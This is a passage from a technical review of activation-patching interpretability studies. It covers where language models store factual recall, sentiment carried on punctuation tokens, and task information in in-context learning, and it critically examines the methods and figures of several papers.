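Later studies have mostly found the early site again. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) traced questions with several right answers and found early MLPs at the subject and attention at the last token, as in GPT-2 XL. The tokens of earlier answers also affected the next answer, since the model has to avoid repeating them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early MLP site at the last subject token in two ordinary language models and in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words and can attend in both directions. The peak is lower in LLaDA and Dream, even among facts that the models predict with similar confidence, which suggests that recall is more spread out in those two.

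There is less agreement about which components matter at that site. Choe and colleagues traced 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA families, early MLPs generally had the largest effects at the last subject token, but in Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects. But corrupting the strongest attention layer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the strongest MLP layer. Choe and colleagues' explanation is that information can bypass a single attention layer, which would be a form of redundancy. When they blocked five consecutive layers, early attention did matter in Qwen. That test measured how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject, not whether the model recalled the right fact. Their tracing also used Gaussian noise and measured probability, so its peaks may be higher than they would be with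 swapped subjects.

In mixture-of-experts models, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) found that one expert in layer 44 of a Qwen3 model had a specific effect on recall. It found no such effect for the selected expert in Mixtral, but patching all the experts that the token had been sent to reproduced the layer's effect. Mixtral's best layer was also uncertain. It was layer 19 for the first set of facts and layer 21 for the second, so the effect belongs to a band of middle layers.

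Hochman and colleagues looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject's tokens for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to answer correctly, using 2,000 facts for each model. At all the layers in between, they replaced the subject's states with states from a prompt about a different subject. Most facts needed several layers, and these were often not consecutive. For about 80% of facts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen, a different set of layers, usually deeper in the model, also worked. It is unclear whether the models use these alternatives when nobody intervenes. Because Hochman and colleagues patched all the subject's tokens as a block, their results show spread over layers but can't show whether information is also spread over the tokens of a name.

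Hochman and colleagues found that, on average, the subject's tokens needed no further processing after about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen. But when they gave this finished state only to the layers above that point, and gave the layers below it states from a different subject, LLaMA failed to give the right answer in 45% of cases and Qwen in 56%. In a separate test, about half of the facts in LLaMA and 64% in Qwen required at least one of the necessary layers to pass information about the subject directly to later tokens. So other positions sometimes start reading from the subject's tokens before those tokens have finished retrieving the fact. If GPT-2 XL works similarly, some of the information has already reached later tokens by layer 15, which would help explain why the best single state there recovers less than half of the effect.

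## Sentiment: information shared between words and punctuation

In factual recall, the best single position recovered a little under half of the effect. Language models divide information more evenly when they process sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative about something. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found that models store the sentiment of a phrase on its emotional words, such as "loves" or "hates", and again on neutral tokens that follow, such as commas, periods and some nouns. Later layers read from both. The paper calls the storage of sentiment on neutral tokens the summarization motif.

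### Two characters and a party

The main experiment uses short stories about two people with opposite tastes. One story begins "Carl hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", and continues with Jack, who loves parties and joins them. Both then receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The metric M is the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous". In the corrupted prompt the two characters swap tastes, so the right answer changes from "excited" to "nervous". The smallest model that could do this task was Pythia-2.8b.

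Tigges and colleagues first looked for the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer. At the last token, these heads attended most to the second "Jack" and to "feels". Those two tokens had received information from heads that attended most to the comma after "Jack loves parties", and less to the words of the phrase. Information about the sentiment can therefore move from "loves" to the comma, then to the second "Jack" and "feels", and then to the last token.

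A noising experiment measured how much of the sentiment information passes through the comma. It patched only the value vectors, the $v_j$ that attention heads read from each position, and kept all attention weights at their clean-run values.

| Patched value vectors | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both phrases, including their commas | −75% |
| Words of both phrases, with the commas held at their clean values | −38% |
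| The two commas alone | −37% |

The two partial effects add up to the joint effect, as in additive spread. Two commas carry about as much of the usable sentiment as all the words before them.

A researcher who patched only the commas would have found a 37% effect and might have concluded that the model stores sentiment in punctuation. Patching only the words, with the commas held fixed, would have supported the opposite conclusion equally well. Measuring how much of the phrase's effect each experiment misses requires patching the words and commas together.

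A researcher could even more easily overlook the commas altogether. If they change "loves" to "hates" and let the model recompute everything after it, the comma picks up the new sentiment too. The effect would then probably be close to the full 75%, and the researcher would attribute all of it to the words. Holding the commas at their clean values separates the two contributions. A search over single positions would also have detected the commas, but only if it included them, and a researcher looking for sentiment has little reason to test punctuation.

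The percentages are probably shares of the gap between the two runs, not shares of the clean logit difference. In a related test on GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues report a 75% drop and a reversed answer in 97% of cases, which makes little sense if a quarter of the original preference remained. On this reading, if M is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one, patching words and commas together would lower M to −1.5 and reverse the answer. Patching only the words would lower M to about +0.7, and patching only the commas would lower it to about +0.8. Neither would reverse the answer, so someone who recorded only which answer the model preferred would have missed both effects.

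On this reading, a quarter of the gap remains after the joint patch. Part of that remainder probably comes from the second half of each sentence, where "avoids" or "joins" also shows how the character feels about parties.

### Why attention had to be frozen

A head's attention weights depend on the states at the positions it reads from, so patching a comma can change both what the head reads there and how much it attends to the comma. Tigges and colleagues wanted to measure only the change in what the head reads. They note that if the attention weights were not frozen, the model could attend to other positions instead of the patched commas.

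Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.4 to "loves", 0.4 to the comma after it, and 0.2 to tokens without sentiment. If "loves" and the comma each have a value of +1, the head's output is 0.8. Patching the comma's value to −1 lowers the output to 0 if the weights stay fixed. But if the patch also moves all the comma's weight to "loves", the output stays at 0.8. The comma would then seem irrelevant, even though it normally supplies half the signal.

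Freezing attention also makes the arithmetic simpler. If $S$ is the set of patched positions and $v'_j$ are the value vectors from the corrupted run, a head's output at position $i$ changes by

$$\Delta r_i = \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

This is a plain sum over positions. In the example, patching either "loves" or the comma alone lowers the output by 0.8, and patching both lowers it by 1.6. With frozen attention, the effects of words and commas on any head that reads both directly must add up exactly. Only later nonlinear steps, such as the feed-forward layers, can keep them from adding up in the final answer. So the match between 38% plus 37% and 75% shows that those later steps changed the sum very little. It is much weaker evidence that the contributions would also add up if attention were not frozen.

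The experiment also does not test how the model picks the right character. To answer correctly, the model has to use Jack's phrase and ignore Carl's, and that choice depends on attention weights, which the patch does not change. The 37% does not measure how well the model would cope without the commas. If attention were not frozen, some heads might take more of the sentiment from the words, as backup heads do when the main ones are disabled. Running the same patches with and without freezing would show how large this compensation is.

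There is some evidence that models use specialized heads to read punctuation. Tigges and colleagues measured the effects head by head and found that some heads responded mainly to patched commas, others mainly to patched words, and one strongly to both. There would probably be more overlap if heads simply attended to whichever tokens carried the most sentiment.

### Distance from the phrase

The balance between words and punctuation depends on how far back the phrase is. Tigges and colleagues ended each character's phrase with a period and added irrelevant text after it, for example about a character's red hat. They divided the effect of patching the periods by the effect of patching the words before them. The last column below converts this ratio into the periods' share of the total, assuming the two effects are additive.

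| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Period effect divided by word effect | Periods' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

With 22 tokens in between, the periods had a 15% larger effect than the words they follow. The ratio could have risen because the periods contribute more or because the words contribute less, and these figures don't show which. The experiment also covers only four short distances in one kind of story. Tigges and colleagues present it as a first step, but suggest that models may rely even more on such summaries in long texts.

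This matters for designing patching experiments, because test prompts are usually short. A researcher who finds that the words dominate in a single sentence could find that the punctuation dominates when the same sentence starts a paragraph. The ratio at zero distance is much lower than the nearly equal split between words and commas in the original stories. The stories differ in more than the punctuation mark, so this difference does not show that commas store sentiment better than periods.

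### A noun in a film review

GPT-2 small shows a weaker version of the pattern. The prompts were artificial film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", followed by "Conclusion: This movie is". Some heads at the last token use the simplest mechanism, reading "incredible" and "enjoyed" directly. Two heads in layer 7 also copy the sentiment to the second "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 read it from there.

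Tigges and colleagues used path patching to patch only the connection between these earlier and later heads. This changed the logit difference by 7% for one of the layer 7 heads and 4% for the other. The noun is a relay position, but most of the sentiment in these short prompts still comes directly from the adjective and the verb.

### Removing one direction from real reviews

Invented stories make controlled pairs easy to build, but the model may process them using unusual mechanisms. Tigges and colleagues therefore also had Pythia-2.8b label sentences from real film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. They kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

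These tests relied on an earlier finding of theirs, that models represent sentiment largely along one direction in the residual stream. If $d$ is a vector of length one in that direction and $x$ is the state at some position, the component $x \cdot d$ is a number that indicates how positive or negative the text is there. Directional ablation removes this component and leaves the rest of the state alone:

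$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

They found $d$ with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for the direction along which swapping activations between two runs changes the answer most. They could then remove $d$ at every token or only at chosen ones.

| Ablation | Loss of logit difference | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 |
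| Sentiment direction at all commas | 18% | 18 |
| Entire comma states, replaced by the average comma state | 17% | 19 |
| Random directions at every token | under 1% | under 1 |

The last row is an important control because the model originally classified all the selected reviews correctly, and any disturbance could only lower its accuracy. Removing random directions barely lowered accuracy, so the losses come from removing the sentiment direction itself.

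Tigges and colleagues emphasize that the commas account for nearly half of the loss in accuracy, 18 of 38 points, but they account for only a quarter of the loss in logit difference, 18 of 71. Accuracy falls only when a review's logit difference changes sign. A moderate ablation may already flip most of the borderline reviews, so removing the rest of the direction lowers accuracy proportionally less than it lowers the logit difference. The logit difference is therefore the better measure of how much sentiment the commas supply. Even a quarter is a lot, since nobody had selected the reviews for having commas right after emotional phrases.

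Replacing the entire comma state did about as much damage as removing one direction from it, so the commas seem to contribute little else to this task. The comparison is useful because the direction is incomplete. In the smaller Pythia-1.4b, swapping the component along $d$ at one layer reversed the answer in all the artificial reviews but in only 53.5% of the real ones. Tigges and colleagues also suspect that the direction combines several more specific kinds of sentiment.

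Unlike the party-story tests, the review tests don't include an ablation of the words with the commas left intact. Without it, the gap of 53 percentage points in logit difference between the first two rows could come from words, periods or nouns, or from sentiment that the commas also hold but that the model can read from other positions.

These results are all for small models from 2023 or earlier, and the most precise measurement of how sentiment is split between words and punctuation uses stories built on one template. The results show that a model can store sentiment at punctuation tokens, but not whether larger models do the same with other kinds of information.

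### Later evidence on punctuation as a store

One way to test whether separators hold usable information is to stop the model from reading most other tokens. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, letting each token attend only to the first three tokens, all earlier punctuation marks and line breaks, and roughly the last 256 tokens. The model solved 77.2% of a set of maths word problems, compared with 77.8% with full attention, while storing 47% as much attention data. Replacing the distant separators with more recent tokens, while storing the same amount of data, lowered the score to about 71%. Keeping tokens at fixed intervals instead of separators also gave clearly worse results, so separators are not interchangeable with other tokens.

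The maths result does not show conclusively that the separators preserve particular facts. The prompt begins with eight worked examples, and the problem itself probably fits within the recent tokens that stay visible, so much of what the separators had to preserve may have been the style of the examples. In a more convincing test, Chen and colleagues hid a piece of information in a long text. The restricted model could find it in most settings, whereas a method that kept only the first and the most recent tokens could not.

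Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's states. Across several model families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. Like a probing result, this shows that the states contain the information but not that the model uses it.

They also deleted punctuation from prompts, which lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a test of long texts from 38.8% to 35.9%, and Mistral-7B's from 37.3% to 32.2%. But deleting a comma also makes the sentence harder to parse, so part of the drop may not come from losing information stored at the comma. Patching avoids this problem because the comma stays in the text and only the model's activations at that position are replaced.

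Interventions on internal states suggest that the role of punctuation varies between models. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, Harry is tall and tall people are round, and the model has to say whether Harry is round. One layer at a time, the researchers zeroed the states of all periods and question marks to test whether they were necessary. They also zeroed the states of all other tokens to test whether the punctuation alone was enough.

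In GPT-2, periods and question marks together were necessary and sufficient in five of twelve layers. This held for one of 24 layers in DeepSeek and for none in Gemma. In three Gemma layers, punctuation was sufficient but not necessary, which indicates that the information was spread redundantly across positions.

The GPT-2 result partly reflects the position of the question mark. In the examples, it is the last token of the prompt, where one would expect a model to gather the information for its answer, so it is unsurprising that the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. The periods provide better evidence of intermediate storage. In layer 7, keeping only the periods was enough for high accuracy, and Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from the periods to the question mark in that layer.

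Another problem with zeroing is that a token sufficient only when nearly all other states are zero may not play that role in a normal run. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark was sufficient when every other state was zero, but accuracy fell as they restored more of the other tokens while keeping the periods at zero. They suggest that the restored tokens dilute the question mark's signal. Swapping states between two matched prompts would be a safer test. They did this for the first period of each prompt, and in GPT-2 the swap most often transferred the other prompt's information in layer 4.

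Separators do not collect all the information that precedes them, either. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that patching the line break between two lines of verse had no measurable effect on rhymes. Patching the last word before the line break did affect them in models with at least four billion parameters.

Much of the other recent evidence comes from how strongly models attend to punctuation. *Think in Sentences* (2026) found that special delimiters inserted between sentences attract more attention than ordinary punctuation. *What Layers When* (2025) trained gates that let a model skip computation for less important tokens, and the gates assigned high importance to punctuation and the start-of-text token in all layers. Both results fit the idea that these tokens store information, but an attention head can attend to a token without taking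 any useful information from it.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) gives some evidence for this possibility. In Mistral-7B, about 60% of all attention went to sinks, mainly the start of the text, which absorb a head's attention when no other token is relevant. Of the remaining attention, 17.3% went to function tokens, such as commas and articles, at least 65 positions back, nearly as much as the 18.4% that went to content words at the same distance. Oskin argues that these distant function tokens serve as anchors, which keep the attention weights in their usual range but hold no information that the head needs.

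These figures are averages over all 1,024 heads on passages from novels. A few heads could still read sentiment from a comma, and the patching results in Pythia-2.8b show that some do. But the figures mean that heavy attention to punctuation cannot replace a patching experiment.

Some newer designs assign the storage role to specific tokens. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes an attention layer that adds a trained summary token to the end of each chunk of text. The summary token can read only its own chunk, and later text can read distant chunks only through their summary tokens. In this layer, patching a distant word cannot directly change what a later token reads, so an experimenter would have to patch the summary token instead.

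## Learning a task from examples in the prompt: no effect from one position, a large effect from many

Patching one position at a time can detect sentiment stored at commas, but it can find nothing when a model has to infer a task from examples. Given "cat → CAT, dog → DOG, bird →", a language model will usually answer "BIRD", although the prompt never mentions capital letters. This is called in-context learning. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tried to replace one task with another by patching. Patching one token never worked. Patching all the example tokens together worked in up to 96% of trials, but it failed for most pairs of tasks. Earlier researchers, however, had switched tasks by patching a single token that Cheng and Zhang did not test.

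### One token and all the example outputs

The main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Each prompt contained five worked examples and a query, with the labels "Input:" and "Output:". The eight tasks included writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters, giving its first letter, doubling a number and classifying a word as positive or negative. The model scored at least 96% on every task.

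Cheng and Zhang patched a position by running ten prompts for a source task, averaging the states at that position, and writing the average into a prompt for a different task, the target. For example, if the source task is capitalizing and the target task is repeating, the unpatched model answers the query "cat" with "cat cat". They counted a transfer if the patched model answered "CAT".

They also trained a probe that assigned each state to the task with the nearest average state. From layer 4 onward, it identified the task from the last token of the fifth example with 100% accuracy. Yet patching either that token or the first token of the query alone produced no transfers at any of the 28 layers. Patching many tokens at layer 8 gave very different results. These figures are for patching states from the capitalizing task into the repeating task, with 50 trials each.

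| Tokens patched at layer 8 | Transfer |
|---|---|
| All example tokens | 96% |
| Example outputs only | 94% |
| Example inputs only | 0% |

Patching a single state from a source prompt into a target prompt tests both whether that position can introduce the source task and whether the target task survives without the position's original state. When Cheng and Zhang patched the last example token at layer 14, the model still solved the target task in 95% of trials. As in threshold spread, the position was neither sufficient to introduce the source task nor necessary for the target task.

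Transfer from patching all example tokens varied greatly by layer. It was 5% at layer 0, 15% at layer 4, 96% at layer 8, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. Cheng and Zhang think early patches fail because the examples' task information is still incomplete, but that can't be the whole explanation. If they had copied all the example states from one real source prompt after the first layer, the other 27 layers would have processed the source examples almost as usual, and transfer should have been close to 100%. Averaging the states over ten prompts is a more likely cause. The prompts contain different words, and early states mostly represent the current word, so their average represents none of them well. Transfer may peak at layer 8 partly because averaging does the least damage there.

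### How many positions it takes

Cheng and Zhang then patched random subsets of the output positions at layer 8 and averaged the results over three task pairs that transferred well.

| Output positions patched | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Patching regular subsets of positions did no better. Patching every other position gave 2%, and patching all the output tokens of one example gave 0%. The paper concludes that each output position contributes necessary information. But the experiments included no number of positions between 10 and 19, so 13 or 15 might be enough.

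The steep rise could also come from the scoring. Transfer is scored as all-or-nothing, so effects that add up gradually across positions can look like a threshold. If 19 positions contributed equally and the two tasks were equally strong, the answer would switch between the ninth and tenth patched positions. The measured rates fit this additive explanation with a slightly later switch, but they also fit a real threshold inside the model. Measuring logit differences could distinguish the two explanations, but Cheng and Zhang report only transfer rates.

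About half of the 19 patched positions are probably labels. Each patched output portion includes the label "Output:", which is likely two tokens, and a capitalized answer, which averages 1.8 tokens, so five examples make 19 tokens. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the answers from that of the labels before them.

Transfer depended on the number of examples in the source prompt but hardly on the number in the target prompt. Source prompts with one, two or three examples produced no transfer into five-example prompts, while source prompts with five produced 93%. Average transfer was 33% with one, two, three or five target examples and 32% with eight. (These averages are lower than 93%, probably because they include pairs that rarely transfer.) In a prompt with one example, the patch can overwrite only that example, yet it worked as often as it did with five. So the patch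 may not need a fixed number of positions, and may only need to leave few examples of the target task intact. The result for eight examples is harder to explain, since five source examples can't fill eight target examples one for one.

### Noise, controls and other models

To test which positions the model needs, Cheng and Zhang added Gaussian noise with three times the activations' usual standard deviation. Noise at the last example token had no effect in any layer. Noise at the first query token lowered accuracy by 53% to 100% in layers 0 to 14, and by at most 7% from layer 16 onward. They conclude that the model needs the query position but no individual example position.

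They noised only one example position, so the second conclusion is broader than the test supports. The first conclusion is less informative than it sounds, because the first query token is at least part of the word that the model has to transform. A model that has lost the word can't capitalize it, even if it knows the task. The results at layer 14 also conflict. Noise at the first query token cut accuracy by more than half, but overwriting the same state with an average from another task left accuracy at 93%. The damage at that layer seems to come from the noise itself, a problem that also affected causal tracing of facts.

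In 20 trials of patching from capitalizing into repeating, states from the true source gave 95% transfer, while states from a random source and noise of the same magnitude both gave 0%. The effect therefore depends on what the patched states contain. Shuffling the source states among the positions still gave 55%, although the paper's text at one point reports 0% for this control. Cheng and Zhang suggest that some shuffled states end up at compatible positions by chance. However, a random shuffle leaves only one state in its original position on average, and ten correctly placed states had produced just 10% transfer. The states seem to partly convey the task in any position, as long as few states from the target task remain.

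The same pair of tasks also transferred in three other small models. In ten trials per model, the transfer rate was 90% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 60% in Llama-3.2-1B and 40% in Gemma-2-2B. With so few trials, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. The best layer was always about 30% of the way through the model.

### Most pairs did not transfer

Patching from capitalizing into repeating was one of the most successful of the 56 task pairs. Cheng and Zhang report an average transfer of 16.7% across all pairs, though the individual values they list average 12.3%. Seven pairs reached 50%, and 43 of the listed values are exactly 0%.

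Some of these zeros may result from the scoring rather than from the model. The patched model still receives the target task's query, but its answer has to be correct for the source task. If the source task is doubling and the query is a word, no answer is correct, so transfer is impossible. This affects all seven pairs with doubling as the source. When capitalizing is the source and doubling is the target, the correct answer to the query 5 is 5, so a model that merely copies the query would count as a success. Cheng and Zhang report 100% transfer from capitalizing to doubling and 0% in reverse. They speculate that general output formats can displace specific ones but not the other way round, though the scoring may be a simpler explanation.

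A fairer comparison uses only tasks that take the same inputs. Capitalizing, repeating, counting letters and giving the first letter all apply to ordinary words. Transfer averages 35% across the 12 pairs of these tasks and reaches 50% in five of them. This is still far below 96%, but the failures are concentrated in the six pairs that involve giving the first letter, which all have 0% transfer. The other six pairs average 70%.

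### Task vectors at the end of the prompt

None of the single-position patches covered the last token of the prompt, the colon before the answer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, had patched this position. They took prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", replaced the real query with a dummy word, and saved the state at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model a new query and an arrow, without examples, and overwrote the arrow's state with the saved one, which they called a task vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. Without examples or a task vector, the models reached only 10% to 20% of that accuracy.

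Those prompts had no other examples that could counteract the patch. Hendel and colleagues also left the examples of one task in the prompt and injected the vector of another task that takes the same inputs. With examples of verbs in the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases. Patching a single position can therefore override all the examples in a prompt, at least for some tasks and models.

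Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads. They looked for heads that raised the probability of the right answer when patched into prompts with shuffled example answers. They then averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for a task $t$, and added up the averages for the set $A$ of the most effective heads:

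$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, $A$ contains ten of the model's 448 heads. Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model, raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% on average over six tasks. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. (These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten examples.)

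The choice of position explains why function vectors work better than averaging over prompts does. Cheng and Zhang argue that averaging captures information from many positions, but their own single-position patches failed even though these were also averages, over ten prompts. Todd and colleagues found that their ten heads attend mostly to the example outputs, so these heads can collect task information from many tokens and write it to the last one, which makes the last token a relay position.

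Cheng and Zhang's layer results fit this account. From layer 16 onward, replacing all the example tokens transferred the source task in at most 10% of trials, probably because tokens after the examples already encoded the target task. Patching the first query token had no effect, so the remaining candidates are the other query tokens and the label at the end. Patching the last token of the prompt between layers 12 and 16 would test this directly.

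Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) found this movement earlier in LLaMA-7B, in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning*. They patched either the last token or the answer tokens of all the examples. When the task was to name a country's capital, both patches worked, but patching the answer tokens had its effect in earlier layers. The information appeared to start at the answer tokens and then gather at the last token.

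Zheng and colleagues found no such gathering when the model had to learn an arbitrary rule, such as answering 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for shorter ones. One example is not enough to define such a task. With strings of a's and b's, the model scored 78% with real examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Patching the answer tokens into a prompt with random answers gave 66%. Patching the last token gave 57%, or 61% with an averaged vector. They saw similar but small differences on most of their other rules. When the rule was whether a digit is at least 5, the averaged vector did slightly better than the answer tokens, 62% against 60%.

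### How reliable one vector is

The first studies of task vectors and function vectors covered only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested the two methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 11 tasks. For each combination of model and task, they chose the best layer and compared the patched model's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table lists the share of combinations that reached each level of accuracy.

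| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |

Task vectors came close to normal performance in about a third of the combinations. They worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and less well in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Cheng and Zhang's main model is both small and instruction-tuned, so a patch on its last token might have failed too.

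Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors sometimes needed far more heads than Todd and colleagues had used. For naming capitals in Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. This shows that the information was spread across heads. They did not test whether patching several positions would have worked where function vectors failed, so their results don't show that the missing information was at other tokens.

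A failure can also mean that the model cannot easily do the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks and six models. The vectors' success correlated with the model's accuracy without examples, at 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model. The vectors seem to select an ability the model already has, which is easier than teaching it an arbitrary rule.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a theoretical reason why one vector may not be enough. They propose that a task vector acts like a single worked example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, one example with input $x_1$ and output $y_1$ leads to the following prediction for a query $x$:

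$$\hat{y} \propto y_1\,(x_1 \cdot x)$$

The dot product is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of $y_1$. This simplified model can't represent a task whose outputs need to vary in more than one direction. Dong and colleagues built one-to-one mapping tasks with this property and confirmed that task vectors fail on them in real language models. Injecting several vectors into a prompt with examples improved performance on a range of tasks. Real models can also retrieve a capital or an antonym from their weights, so the formula probably understates what one vector can do on familiar tasks.

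### What the probe could read

Cheng and Zhang present the contrast between 100% probe accuracy and 0% transfer as evidence that probing fails to predict causal importance. However, the task was easy to probe for, because the last example token belongs to an answer, and an answer such as "positive" or a digit largely identifies the task. After the first layer, the probe already picked the correct task out of eight 75% of the time. The 0% transfer also doesn't mean that this token is unused, since it is one of the tokens that had a large effect when Cheng and Zhang patched them together.

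*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison in three Gemma 3 models. It probes tokens that are identical in every task, such as the "Q" and "A" that label questions and answers. Once the prompt contained a full example, a probe on any of these tokens could identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the example came from. Differences in vocabulary make the tasks easier to tell apart, but accuracy stayed high for a subset of tasks with a shared vocabulary.

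They then patched the state at each type of token into the matching token of a prompt without examples. Patching the colon right before the answer usually restored the task. Patching the "Q", the colon after it, the "A" or the line break had almost no effect for most tasks. Redundancy between examples can't explain these failures, because the patched prompt had no examples that could have masked the effect. The task was readable at those tokens, but patching in a state from one of them was not enough to make the model carry it out.

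For two of the 14 tasks, counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, even the best token recovered less than half the accuracy the model reached with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that these tasks need intermediate steps that the model doesn't condense into one state. Alternatively, the state may be complete, but injecting it can't restart those steps.

### Output templates or misaligned tokens

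Cheng and Zhang believe that the example outputs store output templates, such as "one word" or "word, separator, word", rather than the task itself. Their main evidence is that small format changes prevent transfer. Capitalizing a word did not transfer to capitalizing it and adding a period, and giving a letter count in digits did not transfer to giving it in words. Repeating a word with a space in between transferred to repeating it with a comma in 90% of trials.

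A template alone cannot account for the successful transfers. The patched model had to answer "CAT", and the template "one word" doesn't specify capitals. The same applies to Cheng and Zhang's experiment with two versions of the sentiment task, in which states from prompts that used "positive" and "negative" transferred to prompts that used "good" and "bad" in every trial. A transfer means that the model answered with the source task's labels, so the patch must have carried the labels as well as any template. Cheng and Zhang nevertheless take the result as evidence of an abstract template separate from the labels.

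A rival explanation is that the patch puts states in the wrong places. If every target answer has one extra token, such as a period, and the researcher copies states by position, the second example is off by one token and the fifth by four. The patch may then copy a colon's state onto a word. Cheng and Zhang do not say how they matched positions when prompts had different lengths, so it is hard to judge how large this problem was.

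Their own token counts considerably support the rival explanation. Answers are about two tokens long for capitalizing, repeating, counting and doubling, and one token long for first letters, sentiments and antonyms. In all seven task pairs with at least 50% transfer, both tasks have two-token answers. The rival explanation also fits the failure of all six word-task pairs that involve the first letter.

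Cheng and Zhang consider tokenization as an explanation and reject it, because their best pair has unequal token counts and other pairs with equal counts fail. But the best pair differs by only 0.2 tokens on average, and one of the failing pairs, doubling into counting letters, has no correct answer. Elsewhere they call token count critical, on the evidence that repeating a word transfers to repeating it n times when n is two but not when n is three or four. When n is two, however, both tasks have the same correct answer, so an unpatched model would also score 100%.

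Misalignment doesn't explain every result either. Repeating with a comma should need an extra token, yet it worked in 90% of trials, and shuffled states worked in 55%. Sentiment and antonyms both have one-token answers, and common adjectives are suitable inputs for both, but patching sentiment into antonyms succeeded in only 6% of 50 trials. Similar token counts seem to matter for this kind of patch, but they aren't sufficient.

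*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) avoided the alignment problem in Gemma-2 2B by using corrupted prompts in which every input and output kept its number of tokens. The experiment replaced only what one position reads from another, in all layers at once. When the last token read example outputs from a different prompt for the same task, the model still performed well. When it read outputs from examples with the right kinds of words but the wrong pairings, such as France with London, performance collapsed in four of five tasks. In those tasks, the outputs must convey how inputs relate to outputs, not just a format. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy. For that task, knowing that the answers are sports seems to be enough.

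Bakalova and colleagues also found that the examples affect one another. When each output could receive information only from its own input, the model lost more than 40% of its normal accuracy on capitalizing and on naming capital cities. Connections between examples restored most of the lost accuracy. These connections matter more when some examples are ambiguous. In a task that turns verbs into the past tense, "put" stays the same and could equally be an example of copying. With seven ambiguous examples out of ten, the full model still reached 95% accuracy, but without connections between examples its accuracy fell to 56%. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the unambiguous examples' states with states from a prompt that had no ambiguous examples. The states of the unambiguous examples evidently depended on the ambiguous ones around them. A state can therefore lose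 its effect when a researcher moves it to a prompt with different examples, even if it comes from an unambiguous example of the same task.

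## Images and sound: evidence spread over hundreds of input tokens

The task information in Cheng and Zhang's prompts covered about 19 output tokens. An image commonly takes up hundreds or thousands of tokens (*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models*, 2026), so patching one position is even less likely to show an effect. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues tested nine vision-language models. Patching the last token almost never changed the colour in a model's answer, while patching the whole sequence usually did. They conclude that visual information is distributed across the sequence, but patching the whole sequence would change the answer even if a single token held all the colour information.

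### From pixels to tokens

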